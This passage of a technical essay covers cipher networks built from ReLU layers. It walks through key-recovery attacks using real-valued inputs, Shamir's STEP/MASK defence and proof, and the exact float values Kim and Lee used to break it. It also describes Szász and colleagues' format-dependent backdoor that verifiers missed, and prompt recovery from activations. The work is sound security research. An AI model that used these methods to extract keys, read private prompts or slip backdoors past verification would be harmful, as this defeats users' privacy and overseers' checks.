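Kim's attack is a version of the small-change test on XOR. It takes 128 queries per round, as one would expect if the attacker can run that test separately on each round's XOR layer. Kim also attributes the weakness to "exposing a key-dependent XOR layer" inside the network, and lists "Synthetic Oracle Model" as a keyword. In cryptography, an oracle is whatever answers the attacker's queries, so a synthetic one probably simulates the answers an XOR layer would give. *Neural Leakage–based Cryptanalysis of LowMC with Linear Complexity* (Kim, 2026) also supports this reading. It applies a probing method that "models neural leakage" to LowMC, a cipher used in a digital signature scheme, and decides each key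 bit by majority vote.

An attacker outside the network has no such direct access to the second round. Lozenge, the commenter on Schneier's blog, suggested that an attacker who knows the key of one XOR layer can undo that layer and attack the next. This works for bits, since someone who knows the first round key can choose a plaintext that produces any binary state at the second XOR, but it doesn't carry over easily to fractions. In the back-to-back design, the second XOR takes its input from the column-mixing XORs, which compute absolute values and so never output a negative number. This means the attacker can't send −0.1 there. The S-boxes and column mixing also spread any small change over many bits.

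The design of the network may explain part of the disagreement. Kim's attack applies to corner functions that start to rise less than a full step from their corner, as in the separated XOR. The flat strips in such a network absorb some stray changes, which might let an attacker direct a change to a single bit in the second round. But access to the inner layers seems a more likely explanation. Kim and Lee's 2^39 is the safer estimate of the work needed to break AES-256 when an attacker can only query the whole network.

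### Who can send such inputs

The main objection to all these attacks is that many attackers can't send 0.1 or −0.1 to the cipher. Whether they can depends on how the user's input is processed before it reaches the network's first layer.

When someone sends text to a chatbot, ordinary software converts it into tokens, which are whole numbers, and looks up each token in a fixed table. Clive Robinson similarly noted in the comments on Schneier's post that a language model's input comes from a dictionary. If the service accepts encrypted requests, they arrive as bytes, and software unpacks each byte into eight exact zeros and ones. The attacker can then send only binary queries, so the attacks in this section don't work against such a service.

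**Images.** A typical image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software often divides it by 255 before passing it to the network. An attacker who uploads an image can therefore send fractions such as 77/255, or about 0.302, but cannot send anything below 0 or above 1, even without a separate clipping step. If the designer represents each encrypted bit as a black or white pixel, the S-box attack applies. Moving eight inputs by the smallest possible step, 1/255, lowers the ones in the S-box output to about 0.97, which is enough to change the ciphertext. Some systems also shift and rescale pixel values. If the value standing for 0 is then no longer the lowest one available, the simpler attack on XOR works too. The designer can prevent both attacks by unpacking the image into exact bits in software.

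**Embeddings.** A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of real numbers. Some software for running models accepts embeddings in place of text. Similarly, a phone may run the first layers of a model and send the results to a server, which runs the rest. If the cipher is in the part of the model that receives these numbers, a dishonest user can send it any number the format can represent, including negative ones, and every attack described here works. Public chat services generally accept only text and files, so this is mostly a risk for companies that offer lower-level access to their models.

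Real-valued queries are most natural on analog chips, which compute with voltages or light. The input is a physical signal, and an attacker who controls the signal can set it to 0.3. Noise makes the equality test harder because the same query gives slightly different outputs each time, but the attacker can repeat the query and average the results.

Noise is a more serious problem for the cipher itself. Robinson's argument that noise and distortion would ruin an analog network long before it reached a useful size applies to the natural implementation of AES, though it no longer holds in general, since photonic chips now run real models. Suppose every bit entering an S-box is off by 0.01 towards 0.5. The ones in the S-box output fall to 0.92. If the output has six ones, the table that multiplies it by 2 lowers them further, to 0.52. By the second round, most S-boxes would return zeros whatever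 the plaintext was. An analog version of AES would need extra layers between steps to push the values back towards 0 and 1. Those layers would also change how small differences spread, so the attacks would need retesting on that design.

Anyone who has the model file can read a key stored in it, so the attacks matter most where an outsider can't open the file but can send arbitrary numbers to the network. That is possible with a server that accepts embeddings or a sealed chip in the attacker's hands, but not with an ordinary chatbot.

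## A transformation that makes real-valued queries harmless

The separated XOR, the back-to-back XOR and the clipped network each needed a slightly different attack, and nobody can list every attack in advance. An owner who can't stop a neural cipher from receiving fractions therefore can't rely on blocking known attacks one by one. Gerault and colleagues looked for one defence against all attacks. Shamir says they were sceptical at first, because real-valued queries help attackers so much. He compares these attackers to those who measure a computer's power consumption, against whom cryptographers know no perfect defence. The team then found a construction that works for any cipher and proved it secure in exact arithmetic.

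### What the defence has to achieve

A defence can realistically aim to ensure that non-binary queries reveal nothing more than binary queries do. It cannot make real-valued queries reveal nothing, because binary queries are also real-valued and a correct network answers them with genuine ciphertexts. In principle, a few pairs of plaintext and ciphertext are enough to identify an AES key, and AES is secure only because nobody can search through 2^128 candidates.

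Cryptographers define "nothing extra" precisely using a simulator, a program without the key that can send binary inputs to the ordinary cipher and read the results. If the simulator can compute exactly what the network would return for any real-valued query, then an attacker could compute it too, using only binary queries.

In symbols, let F be the cipher under some secret key, taking n bits to m bits, and let N be the network that implements it, taking n real numbers to m real numbers. The network has to meet two conditions:

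- Correctness: N(b) = F(b) for every key and every b in {0,1}^n.
- Security: there is an efficient program S such that S^F(x) = N(x) for every key and every x in R^n. The superscript means that S can make binary queries to F, but it never receives the key.

Suppose someone finds an attack that recovers the key from the network with q real-valued queries. They could then run the same attack against ordinary AES and let S answer its queries. Because S's answers are indistinguishable from the network's, the attack would recover the AES key. If S needs at most one binary query per answer, this would take at most q queries to AES. Any working attack on the network, whatever its method, is therefore also an attack on AES. The same argument covers attackers with other goals, such as predicting the ciphertext of a new message.

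The definition covers only what an attacker can learn from outputs, and Shamir assumes a hidden key, so the guarantee doesn't apply when someone reads the model file or measures the chip's power consumption. The definition also compares the network only with the cipher it implements, so a network that implements a broken cipher can meet both conditions and still be useless.

### Why rounding is not enough

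A ReLU network can't round every input to a bit before running the cipher, though ordinary software can do this in one line. If the network could, security would follow immediately, because the simulator could round the inputs in the same way.

A network built from sums and ReLUs can't map every real input to 0 or 1 while leaving 0 and 1 unchanged. Sums and ReLUs are continuous, so the network computes a continuous function. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1 takes every value in between, including 1/2. Rounding all the coordinates together doesn't help, because the last output still passes through 1/2 somewhere on the straight line from 000 to 001.

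A steeper function only narrows the range of inputs that it fails to round. With a slope of 1,000, the range is 1/1,000 wide. A range that narrow would be good enough against random errors, but an attacker who knows the design can pick a number inside it.

The cipher inevitably receives some meaningless values between 0 and 1. In Shamir's solution, the network fades its output to zero before this happens and restores it afterwards.

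### STEP, MASK and the final ReLU

The protective transformation leaves the cipher network as it is and adds layers before and after it. Each input coordinate first goes through a steep step function:

STEP(x) = 3 · (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)).

STEP(x) is 0 when x ≤ 1/3 and 1 when x ≥ 2/3, and it rises linearly in between. It maps −7 and 0.1 to exactly 0, and 0.9 and 40 to exactly 1.

Only coordinates strictly between 1/3 and 2/3 still reach the cipher as fractions. Shamir calls the set of inputs with at least one such coordinate the "danger zone". For two inputs, it consists of a vertical and a horizontal strip that cross and divide the plane into four regions. For 128 inputs, it divides the space into 2^128 regions, each containing exactly one binary point. Every input in a region reaches the cipher as that region's binary point.

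The network also has to detect the danger zone. For each coordinate it computes

RECT(x) = 3 · (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3) + ReLU(x − 1)).

RECT is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1/3, stays at 1 until x = 2/3, and falls back to 0 at x = 1, where it remains. MASK is the sum of RECT over all the coordinates:

MASK(x1, …, xn) = RECT(x1) + … + RECT(xn).

RECT is never negative, so a single coordinate in the middle third makes MASK at least 1. MASK is 0 at a binary point.

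Both sets of slides omit the factor of 3 from RECT, which must be a slip. Without it, RECT peaks at 1/3, so MASK could be as low as 1/3 in the danger zone, but according to the slides it is at least 1 there. The slides also write the thirds as 0.33 and 0.66, which would make STEP level off at 0.99 instead of 1, so the construction needs exact thirds.

At the other end, the network applies STEP to each output of the cipher, subtracts MASK and applies a last ReLU. If C is the unprotected cipher network, output j of the protected network is

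N_j(x) = ReLU( STEP( C_j(STEP(x1), …, STEP(xn)) ) − MASK(x1, …, xn) ).

In the danger zone, this subtracts at least 1 from a number that is at most 1, so the ReLU outputs 0. RECT reaches 1 exactly where STEP starts to rise, so the output is already black when the cipher's input begins to change.

Shamir calls each of these parts crucial. Without the first STEP, an input of 0.1 would reach the cipher unchanged while the output was still visible. Without MASK, the attacker could see what the cipher does with fractions. The STEP on the outputs is needed because an arbitrary cipher network might return 50 for a fractional input, and subtracting 1 from 50 would not hide the output.

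The natural implementation of AES doesn't need the output STEP, at least in exact arithmetic. Once all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, no XOR can output more than 1. At most two corner functions in a table are nonzero for any one input, and they sum to at most 1. That STEP extends the guarantee to networks built in other ways.

### A two-bit example

A toy cipher that XORs two bits with the key 10 would be worthless in practice, but the protective layers work on it exactly as they do on AES. The table follows three inputs through the toy cipher's network: a binary point, a point in the danger zone, and a point between the two.

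| Input | After STEP | Cipher output | After output STEP | MASK | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (0.1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.3 | (0.7, 0.7) |
| (0.4, 1) | (0.2, 1) | (0.8, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) |

At (0.4, 1) the cipher receives a fraction. If the first key bit were 0, the cipher's first output would be 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the output STEP would turn that into 0 instead of 1. The final output is (0, 0) either way. With RECT as printed on the slides, MASK would be only 1/3. The final output would then be (2/3, 2/3) for the key 10 and (0, 2/3) for the key 00, so the query would reveal the first key bit.

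At (0.1, 1) the output is not zero, but the attacker can predict the effect of the fraction. The simplest attack on XOR compares the outputs when the first input is −0.1 and when it is 0.1. Here the outputs are (1, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If the first key bit were 0, the outputs would be (0, 1) and (0, 0.7). In both cases every 1 drops by 0.3, which the attacker could have calculated in advance.

The S-box attack fails for the same reason. The attacker replaces the zeros and ones of one plaintext byte with 0.01 and 0.99, and looks for the single byte value for which this leaves the ciphertext unchanged. The first STEP now restores the exact bits, and MASK is 8 × 0.03 = 0.24. Every 1 in the ciphertext becomes 0.76 whichever byte value the attacker tries, so the attacker can no longer identify the correct value.

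### The proof

To prove security, it is enough to write down the simulator and check its answers. Given a query x, it does the following:

1. If any coordinate of x is strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, it returns m zeros and stops.
2. Otherwise it replaces every coordinate that is at most 1/3 with 0 and every coordinate that is at least 2/3 with 1. Call the resulting binary string b.
3. It sends b to the ordinary cipher and receives F(b).
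4. It computes MASK(x), subtracts it from each bit of F(b), replaces negative results with 0, and returns the list.

None of these steps uses the key, since the formula for MASK contains only x.

If x is in the danger zone, some coordinate has a RECT of 1 and the others have a RECT of at least 0, so MASK is at least 1. Since the output STEP never exceeds 1, the protected network outputs all zeros, as the simulator does.

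If x is outside the danger zone, STEP turns each coordinate into the bit that the simulator chose in its second step, so the cipher network receives b. The network is correct on bits, so it outputs F(b), which the output STEP does not change. The last ReLU then gives ReLU(F_j(b) − MASK(x)) for each output j, which is also what the simulator returns. If x is already binary, then b = x and MASK(x) = 0, so the output is F(x), as correctness requires.

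The simulator's answers are identical to the network's for every key and every input. The proof involves no probabilities and assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power, and the simulator makes at most one binary query per answer. An attacker therefore learns no more from a million real-valued queries than from a million ordinary AES blocks.

The proof requires the inner network only to give the right answers on bits, so a designer can start with the easily broken natural implementation, or with a network for some other cipher or hash function. Kim and Lee call the construction the "Secure Blackbox Transformation". Signature checks need a differently worded guarantee, because they have no secret key to protect. The proof also requires STEP to return exactly 0 or 1 outside the danger zone. On real hardware it doesn't always do so, and Kim and Lee used this to recover the key of a protected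 network.

### Zeros, fractions and noise

The definition protects the key, but the protected network still behaves differently from ordinary AES in some respects. An outsider normally can't control what a forged ciphertext decrypts to. With a protected decryption network, anyone can send 0.5 in one position and make the block decrypt to 128 zeros. The key is still safe because the simulator can do this too, but the rest of the model receives a block that the attacker chose. The designer should make the model treat an all-zero block as an error. An authorisation check should likewise use 1 for "accept", so that a faded output counts as a refusal.

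Inputs outside the danger zone can still produce fractional outputs such as 0.7, which the next layers must handle. If the network decrypts a request and then checks an authentication code, the simplest solution is to treat both steps as one function and put the protective layers around that function. The check then never receives a fractional bit. A language model that comes after the check might still receive one, and the proof does not cover how it would respond.

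Noise is a bigger practical problem. MASK adds up the deviations of all the coordinates, so many small errors can have the same effect as one large one. If each of 128 inputs is off by 0.003 towards the middle, MASK is 128 × 3 × 0.003 = 1.15, and an honest user gets only zeros. The user can send exact bits on a digital computer, but on a photonic or other analog chip, errors of this size could make the protected cipher unusable.

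A small change to RECT would fix this at the input. The proof requires only that MASK is 0 at binary points, is at least 1 in the danger zone and does not depend on the key. RECT could therefore stay at 0 until x = 0.1, rise to 1 at x = 1/3, and fall from 1 at x = 2/3 to 0 at x = 0.9. Input errors of up to 0.1 would then have no effect, but the change would not address noise inside the cipher's own layers.

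### What the protection costs

Gerault, Shamir and colleagues say the transformation adds a constant number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. The formulas above give the figures for AES. STEP and RECT share two of their ReLUs, so each input needs four neurons. Each output needs two for STEP and one for the final ReLU. With 128 inputs and 128 outputs, that makes 896 neurons in three extra layers. The network also has to carry the value of MASK past the cipher, which takes one more neuron per layer unless the design allows a direct connection. The total is under 1,000 extra neurons, about 0.2% of the nearly half a million in a literal construction of AES.

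The running time barely changes either. In the benchmark that Gerault, Shamir and colleagues published with their code, protection added 2.8% to the time for encrypting one block and 0.3% to the time for 10,000 blocks. Both increases are roughly 0.01 milliseconds, so most of the added time is probably the fixed time needed to start a few more layers. The 0.3% is also smaller than the standard deviation of the throughput at 10,000 blocks, which was between 0.6% and 0.9%.

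### How strong the underlying ciphers are

Because the guarantee reduces the network's security to the cipher's, any progress in breaking AES carries over to neural AES. According to Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, the best single-key attacks on full AES beat trying every key by only about two bits, which for AES-128 means about 2^126 steps instead of 2^128.

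Nasr and Carlini, who work at Anthropic, also report a new attack on a weakened version of AES-128 with seven of its ten rounds. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's AI models, found it almost without human help. In attacks of this kind, the attacker first builds a huge table of the patterns that the middle rounds can produce, then guesses some bytes of the outer round keys, uses the guess to strip off the outer rounds, and looks up the result in the table. The previous best version, from 2013, required guessing nine key bytes. The model found a way to summarise the patterns so that one of the nine no longer matters, which cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256. The running time falls from 2^99 encryptions to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts.

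This attack is no danger to a neural cipher. It is limited to seven rounds and needs the ciphertexts of 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which would take about 5 × 10^17 years to produce at the benchmark speed of the basic neural AES. Aumasson, in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), considers it more significant that the model produced nothing stronger. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), calls the gain modest. He expects ciphers like AES to hold up well because their designers deliberately made them messy and hard to untangle.

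A designer could save neurons by using a lighter cipher, but it may have a smaller security margin. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The attack needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, whereas the best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts. The full cipher is still unbroken, but AES has had far more scrutiny, and the protective layers need the same number of neurons with either cipher.

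Digital signatures are less settled. Most signatures in use today rely on elliptic curves or RSA, both of which a large quantum computer could break. Many of the replacements rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions) that seem hard even for quantum computers. NIST has standardised one such signature, ML-DSA, and is considering others.

One of the candidates, HAWK, lost much of its security in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in its lattice. Anthropic estimates that recovering a key from the smallest version, HAWK-256, takes 2^38 steps instead of 2^64. Aumasson estimates that HAWK-512 has at most 108 bits of security instead of the intended 128, and speculates that it may have as few as 81. Anthropic describes the attack as halving HAWK's effective key size, but in these estimates the number of bits falls by less than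 half. The weakness is specific to HAWK. Green says the attack doesn't work on Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising, because Falcon rests on a different hard problem.

At the end of November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices by an internal version of Claude. One describes a new quantum attack on ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the matching standard for exchanging keys. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) also describes both standards as still secure.

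*AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on December 5 that they had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies haven't named the algorithms or said whether an attack would need a quantum computer. They say NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and both intend to switch their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by the middle of 2027. In March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certain elliptic-curve keys that certificate authorities use to vouch for websites. This suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key algorithms, such as those based on elliptic curves, and not in AES, which the move to post-quantum cryptography doesn't replace. Anyone who builds a signature check into a network now has good reason to choose ML-DSA over an elliptic-curve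 signature, particularly if changing the algorithm later would mean replacing the chip.

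## How floating-point rounding breaks the guarantee

The attack by Kim and Lee on protected AES exploits the rounding errors that computers make with real numbers.

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore grows with their size. It is about 0.00000006 just below 1, 0.25 between 2^21 and 2^22, and at least 2 above 2^24 (about 16.8 million). After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. The rounding error is tiny compared with a large result, but if the next step subtracts a nearly equal number, the leading digits cancel and the error can be most of what remains. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity,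 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which comes to 0 in float32 but 1 in the 64-bit format, float64.

The protective layers do this kind of subtraction. STEP, the function that pushes each input towards 0 or 1, subtracts x − 2/3 from x − 1/3. When x is in the millions, both numbers are large and almost equal.

### 128 queries against protected AES

Kim and Lee's 128-query key recovery uses an input value that the defence fails to round to 0 or 1. They found such a value in each of four common formats (float32, float64, float16 and bfloat16) and confirmed that the attack recovers the key in all of them. The attack demonstrations that Gerault, Shamir and colleagues published with their code run only against unprotected designs, so they could not have exposed this rounding failure.

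Such a value can arise in float32 when, for example, x = 2^22 = 4,194,304. This example is not a reconstruction of Kim and Lee's attack. The exact value of x − 1/3 is 4,194,303.666…, which float32 rounds to 4,194,303.75. The exact value of x − 2/3 is 4,194,303.333…, which it rounds to 4,194,303.25. The rounded values differ by 0.5 instead of 1/3, so STEP returns 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 where exact arithmetic gives 1. The thresholds printed on Shamir's slides, 0.33 and 0.66, give the same result.

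Other formats have the same problem at a different x:

| Format | Binary digits | x | x − 1/3, rounded | x − 2/3, rounded | STEP(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 64 | 63.75 | 63.25 | 1.5 |
| float16 | 11 | 512 | 511.75 | 511.25 | 1.5 |
| float32 | 24 | 2^22 | 2^22 − 0.25 | 2^22 − 0.75 | 1.5 |
| float64 | 53 | 2^51 | 2^51 − 0.25 | 2^51 − 0.75 | 1.5 |

Higher precision only moves the bad input further out. In bfloat16, a format designed for neural networks, an input of 64 is enough.

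MASK should black out the output whenever the cipher receives a fraction, but here it leaves the output fully visible because the two rounding errors are equal and opposite. The errors add up in STEP, which takes the difference of the two numbers, but cancel in MASK, which uses their sum: 4,194,304 − 4,194,303.75 − 4,194,303.25 + 4,194,303 = 0.

The first XOR computes |x − k|, so it now outputs 1.5 if the key bit is 0 and 0.5 if it is 1. An output of 0.5 keeps every later value between 0 and 1, but with 1.5 the outputs of the next S-box can reach 5, and later S-boxes magnify such numbers greatly. By a rough calculation, most values would be far above 2^24 by the end of the cipher, and the output STEP returns 0 in float32 for values that large. The ciphertext would then be mostly zeros (or error codes, if the numbers overflow) if the key bit is 0, and would probably look like an ordinary block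 if it is 1. One query per key bit would be enough, which matches Kim and Lee's total of 128.

The result also depends on when the software multiplies by 3. If it multiplies each ReLU output before subtracting, the products round to 12,582,911 and 12,582,910, and STEP returns the correct value of 1. An attacker could then try x = 2^24, where STEP returns 3 if the software subtracts first and 4 if it multiplies first.

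All these inputs are far outside the range from 0 to 1. The value Kim and Lee used must be outside it too, because they stop the attack by limiting inputs to that range. The attack therefore works through embeddings but not through ordinary image uploads.

### Clamping the inputs first

Kim and Lee's repair adds a clamp before STEP that clips every input to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping alone did not protect the natural implementation, because small fractions still broke it. In this design, STEP and MASK handle those fractions, so the clamp only has to keep large numbers from reaching STEP.

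In exact arithmetic, the network computes the same function with or without the clamp, so the old proof applies unchanged. STEP is already 0 for every negative input and 1 for every input above 1, so clamping x first gives the same result. Each coordinate's contribution to MASK is 0 at both ends of the clamp's range and everywhere outside it, so MASK is the same too.

The obvious formula for the clamp, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), also subtracts two large numbers when x is large, so rounding can break it. In float32, if x = 16,777,218, then x − 1 rounds to 16,777,216 and the clamp returns 2 instead of 1. A safer formula is 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). For a large x, the inner subtraction gives a large negative number, which the outer ReLU turns into 0, so the result is exactly 1 regardless of rounding error. This takes two neurons per input, or 256 for AES.

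### What the clamp leaves open

The clamp doesn't affect rounding errors for inputs between 0 and 1. Neither 1/3 nor 2/3 has an exact binary form, so in float64 an honest input of 1, which should contribute 0 to MASK, contributes about −3.3 × 10^−16 if the software follows the formula as written. Suppose the attacker sets one coordinate to 0.4 and the other 127 to bits, 64 of them ones. MASK should be 1, but the small errors lower it by about 2 × 10^−14. Wherever the output STEP gives 1, the network returns that amount instead of 0. The attacker therefore gets a faint trace of what the cipher does with a fraction, which the proof rules out. It is unclear whether this would be enough to recover a key. Doubling MASK would remove the trace without affecting the proof for exact arithmetic.

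**Infinities and NaN.** Kim and Lee's clamp handles every finite input, but floating-point formats also include infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity. *TorchLean* (2026), on formalising neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, lists both among the features that can invalidate guarantees proved for real numbers. A neuron normally multiplies every input by a weight, even when the weight is zero, and zero times infinity is NaN, so one infinite coordinate can turn a whole layer into NaN. Software also differs on whether max(NaN, 0) is NaN or 0. The attacker learns nothing if the output is NaN whatever the key, but the proof for exact arithmetic does not cover whether this happens. A short program in front of the network could reject infinite and NaN inputs, but it would also make the network's protective layers unnecessary.

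In floating point, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Parallel hardware splits a long sum into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of inputs it processes together. Szász and colleagues used this to hide a backdoor in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The backdoor switched on only when a particular sum differed from its value in left-to-right order. On a graphics chip running the PyTorch framework, the network classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

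That network was designed to be sensitive to order, and a clamped cipher has no sums of huge numbers that an attacker could exploit through the inputs. But MASK adds 128 terms, and another machine may add them in a different order, which can change the last digits of the sum. A designer who finds no leak on one machine therefore can't assume there is none on another.

**Quantised weights.** Companies often shrink a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which changes the constants in the protective layers. If the format stores only multiples of 1/8, the thresholds 1/3 and 2/3 become 3/8 and 5/8. STEP then turns an honest 1 into 0.75, which would ruin the encryption. The designer could move the thresholds to 1/4 and 3/4, which binary formats store exactly, and adjust the slopes to match. The clamp would still be needed, because with these thresholds in float32, STEP(2^23) is 2. The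 XOR then returns 2 if the key bit is 0 and 1 if it is 1. An honest 0 also gives 1 when the key bit is 1, so the attacker can read the key bit by checking whether the ciphertext matches that of an ordinary query with a 0 in that position.

Kim and Lee leave open whether the whole construction can be proved secure in finite precision. Such a proof would need a simulator that reproduces the network's output exactly, including its rounding errors. A proof looks feasible for one fixed format and order of operations. For instance, float32 computes STEP without any rounding error when the thresholds are 1/4 and 3/4 and inputs are clamped to the range from 0 to 1. A theorem covering every chip and software library would be much harder to prove.

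### The same gap in formal verification

Researchers who verify neural networks ran into this problem earlier. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network, typically that no small change to a given image can change the network's answer. Most verifiers model the network using real-number arithmetic, but the network itself runs in floating point.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for images that contradict such proofs. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it, and took the permitted variation that came closest to changing the network's answer. Then they randomly adjusted its pixels, by at most 0.0000002 at a time, until rounding errors changed the answer. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same calculation and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest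 implementation, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

The gap can be much wider if the attacker also designs the network. Szász and colleagues built a neuron that computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is 2^24 for float32 and 2^53 for float64. It outputs 0 in the chosen format and 1 in a more precise one, so it can switch a backdoor on or off depending on the format. Every verifier they tested missed a backdoor of this kind, as well as the hardest of their three backdoors based on the order of additions. They say that running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the verifier would still check a different function from the one the hardware computes. The proof for protected AES has the same limitation.

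The cipher's guarantee is more fragile than the verifier's. Jia and Rinard needed images at the very edge of what the verifier would certify, and most of their attempts failed. Kim and Lee's attack uses a value that an attacker can calculate in advance from the number format, and it recovers a secret that is the same for every query.

Some of the remedies also apply here. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps that are large compared with any possible rounding error. The network can then remove the error by rounding each result to the nearest permitted multiple. A cipher would need hardware that rounds between layers, and such hardware could also round the inputs to bits. Another remedy is to calculate in advance how large each value can become. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) does this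 for networks that run on encrypted data, where designers had estimated the ranges from samples. Small changes to ordinary inputs could push values out of those ranges, and in one image classifier this corrupted the output for about 47% of the inputs. Calculating bounds that hold for every possible input prevents this corruption.

*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) proposes a more ambitious approach, which is to change the hardware. Its chips would implement real numbers directly, so a proof about real numbers would also apply to the device. On such a chip, STEP would return exactly 1 for an input of 2^22. The work is still exploratory.

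## Running a network on encrypted inputs

How to keep a request to a model private depends on whom the user distrusts. A neural cipher hides the request from everyone between the user and the network's first layers, but not from whoever runs the network. To hide it from the operator as well, designers have tried scrambling the data with a secret key and training or adapting the network to work on the scrambled version. They have also tried fully homomorphic encryption, which keeps the data encrypted throughout the computation.

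### Decrypting inside the network

If a network decrypts a request in its first layers, the request is unreadable on the internet, on the operator's disks and in the software that receives and queues it. After those layers, the plaintext is in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. If the designer fixes one key in the network, all users have to share it, and any of them could decrypt another user's intercepted request. An outsider could do the same after extracting the key with real-valued queries, as Kim and Lee did through rounding errors. If each user has a separate key, the network has to take that key as an input, and some part of the operator's system has to store it.

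The answer must be encrypted too. A language model outputs a score for every possible next token, and ordinary software outside the network usually picks one. The answer therefore comes out in readable form unless the designer moves that choice into the network and encrypts the result there.

Protected AES adds little running time to a large model, but the percentage varies widely across the benchmarks that Gerault, Shamir and colleagues published with their code. On 2,048 tokens, it added 21% for GPT-2 Large and 0.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. On 10,000 blocks, it added 2% for GPT-2 Large.

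The two GPT-2 figures differ because a smaller workload reduces GPT-2's time much more than the cipher's. The 2,048-token workload has about a twentieth as many blocks. GPT-2 finishes it 18 times faster, but the cipher's time falls only from 11.1 to 6.18 milliseconds. A straight line through the two AES timings gives a fixed overhead of about 5.9 milliseconds plus half a microsecond per block, so almost all the cipher's time on a short request is overhead. A better-tuned system could probably avoid most of it, since the cipher's own benchmark encrypted a single block in 0.354 milliseconds.

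The Llama figure probably understates the cipher's relative overhead. Llama 3.1 8B has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large but took 59 times as long to run. If it had taken only ten times as long, the cipher would have added about 2%. But all these runs process a batch of tokens at once. Generating an answer takes another pass through the model for every new token, while the prompt needs decrypting only once, so the cipher should take up a smaller share of the running time over a whole conversation.

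### Reading a prompt from the activations

An operator who wants to read requests doesn't have to look at the layer right after the cipher. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, reconstructed prompts from activations at six different depths of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker needs the model's weights, which the operator has, and works through the prompt one token at a time:

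1. The attacker runs the model on every possible one-token prompt, up to the layer where they observed the activations.
2. The token whose activations match the first ones observed is the first token of the prompt.
3. The attacker keeps that token, tries every possible second token after it, and continues in this way to the end.

This works because, in these models, the activations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker can guess the prompt one token at a time. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a 50-token prompt takes at most 6.4 million trials, even though there are about 10^255 possible prompts of that length. Thomas and colleagues also used a language model to suggest likely tokens first, which reduced the average to about 100 trials per token and the total time to around two minutes.

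Because of rounding, the attacker's activations can differ slightly from the observed ones even when the token is right, so the attack accepts the first token whose activations are within a small distance of the observed ones. This could let wrong tokens through, but different tokens turned out to produce activations that are far enough apart. On 1,000 test prompts, truncated to at most 50 tokens, the attack recovered every prompt perfectly from Gemma at all six depths and at least 99.7% of them from Llama.

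An attacker may not need all the activations. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tested Granite, a model that keeps a running summary of the conversation in memory. Using a random 0.149% of the numbers in that summary, the attack identified a private condition from the conversation in 69% of cases in one run and 83% in another, against 25% for guessing. The people in these conversations were new to the attack. Adding noise reduced accuracy to between 37% and 42% at the higher of two noise levels.

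An intruder on the operator's machine could read prompts in the same ways.

### Shuffling the activations

Some schemes let another party see activations, but only after shuffling them. *PermLLM* (2024) describes one in which a user and a model provider keep their data private from each other, and a third party prepares random numbers in advance. The user and provider hold most values as secret shares, which are random-looking numbers that add up to the real value. Weighted sums are easy to compute on shares, but functions such as ReLU are slow. The scheme therefore shuffles the values in a secret order and reveals them to one party, which applies the function directly. Shuffling doesn't affect the calculation, because a function that acts on each number separately gives the same results in any order.

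Speed is the reason for doing this. Thomas and colleagues estimate that fully cryptographic protocols of this kind run thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. *PermLLM* reports reducing computation and communication overhead by orders of magnitude on a model with more than six billion parameters.

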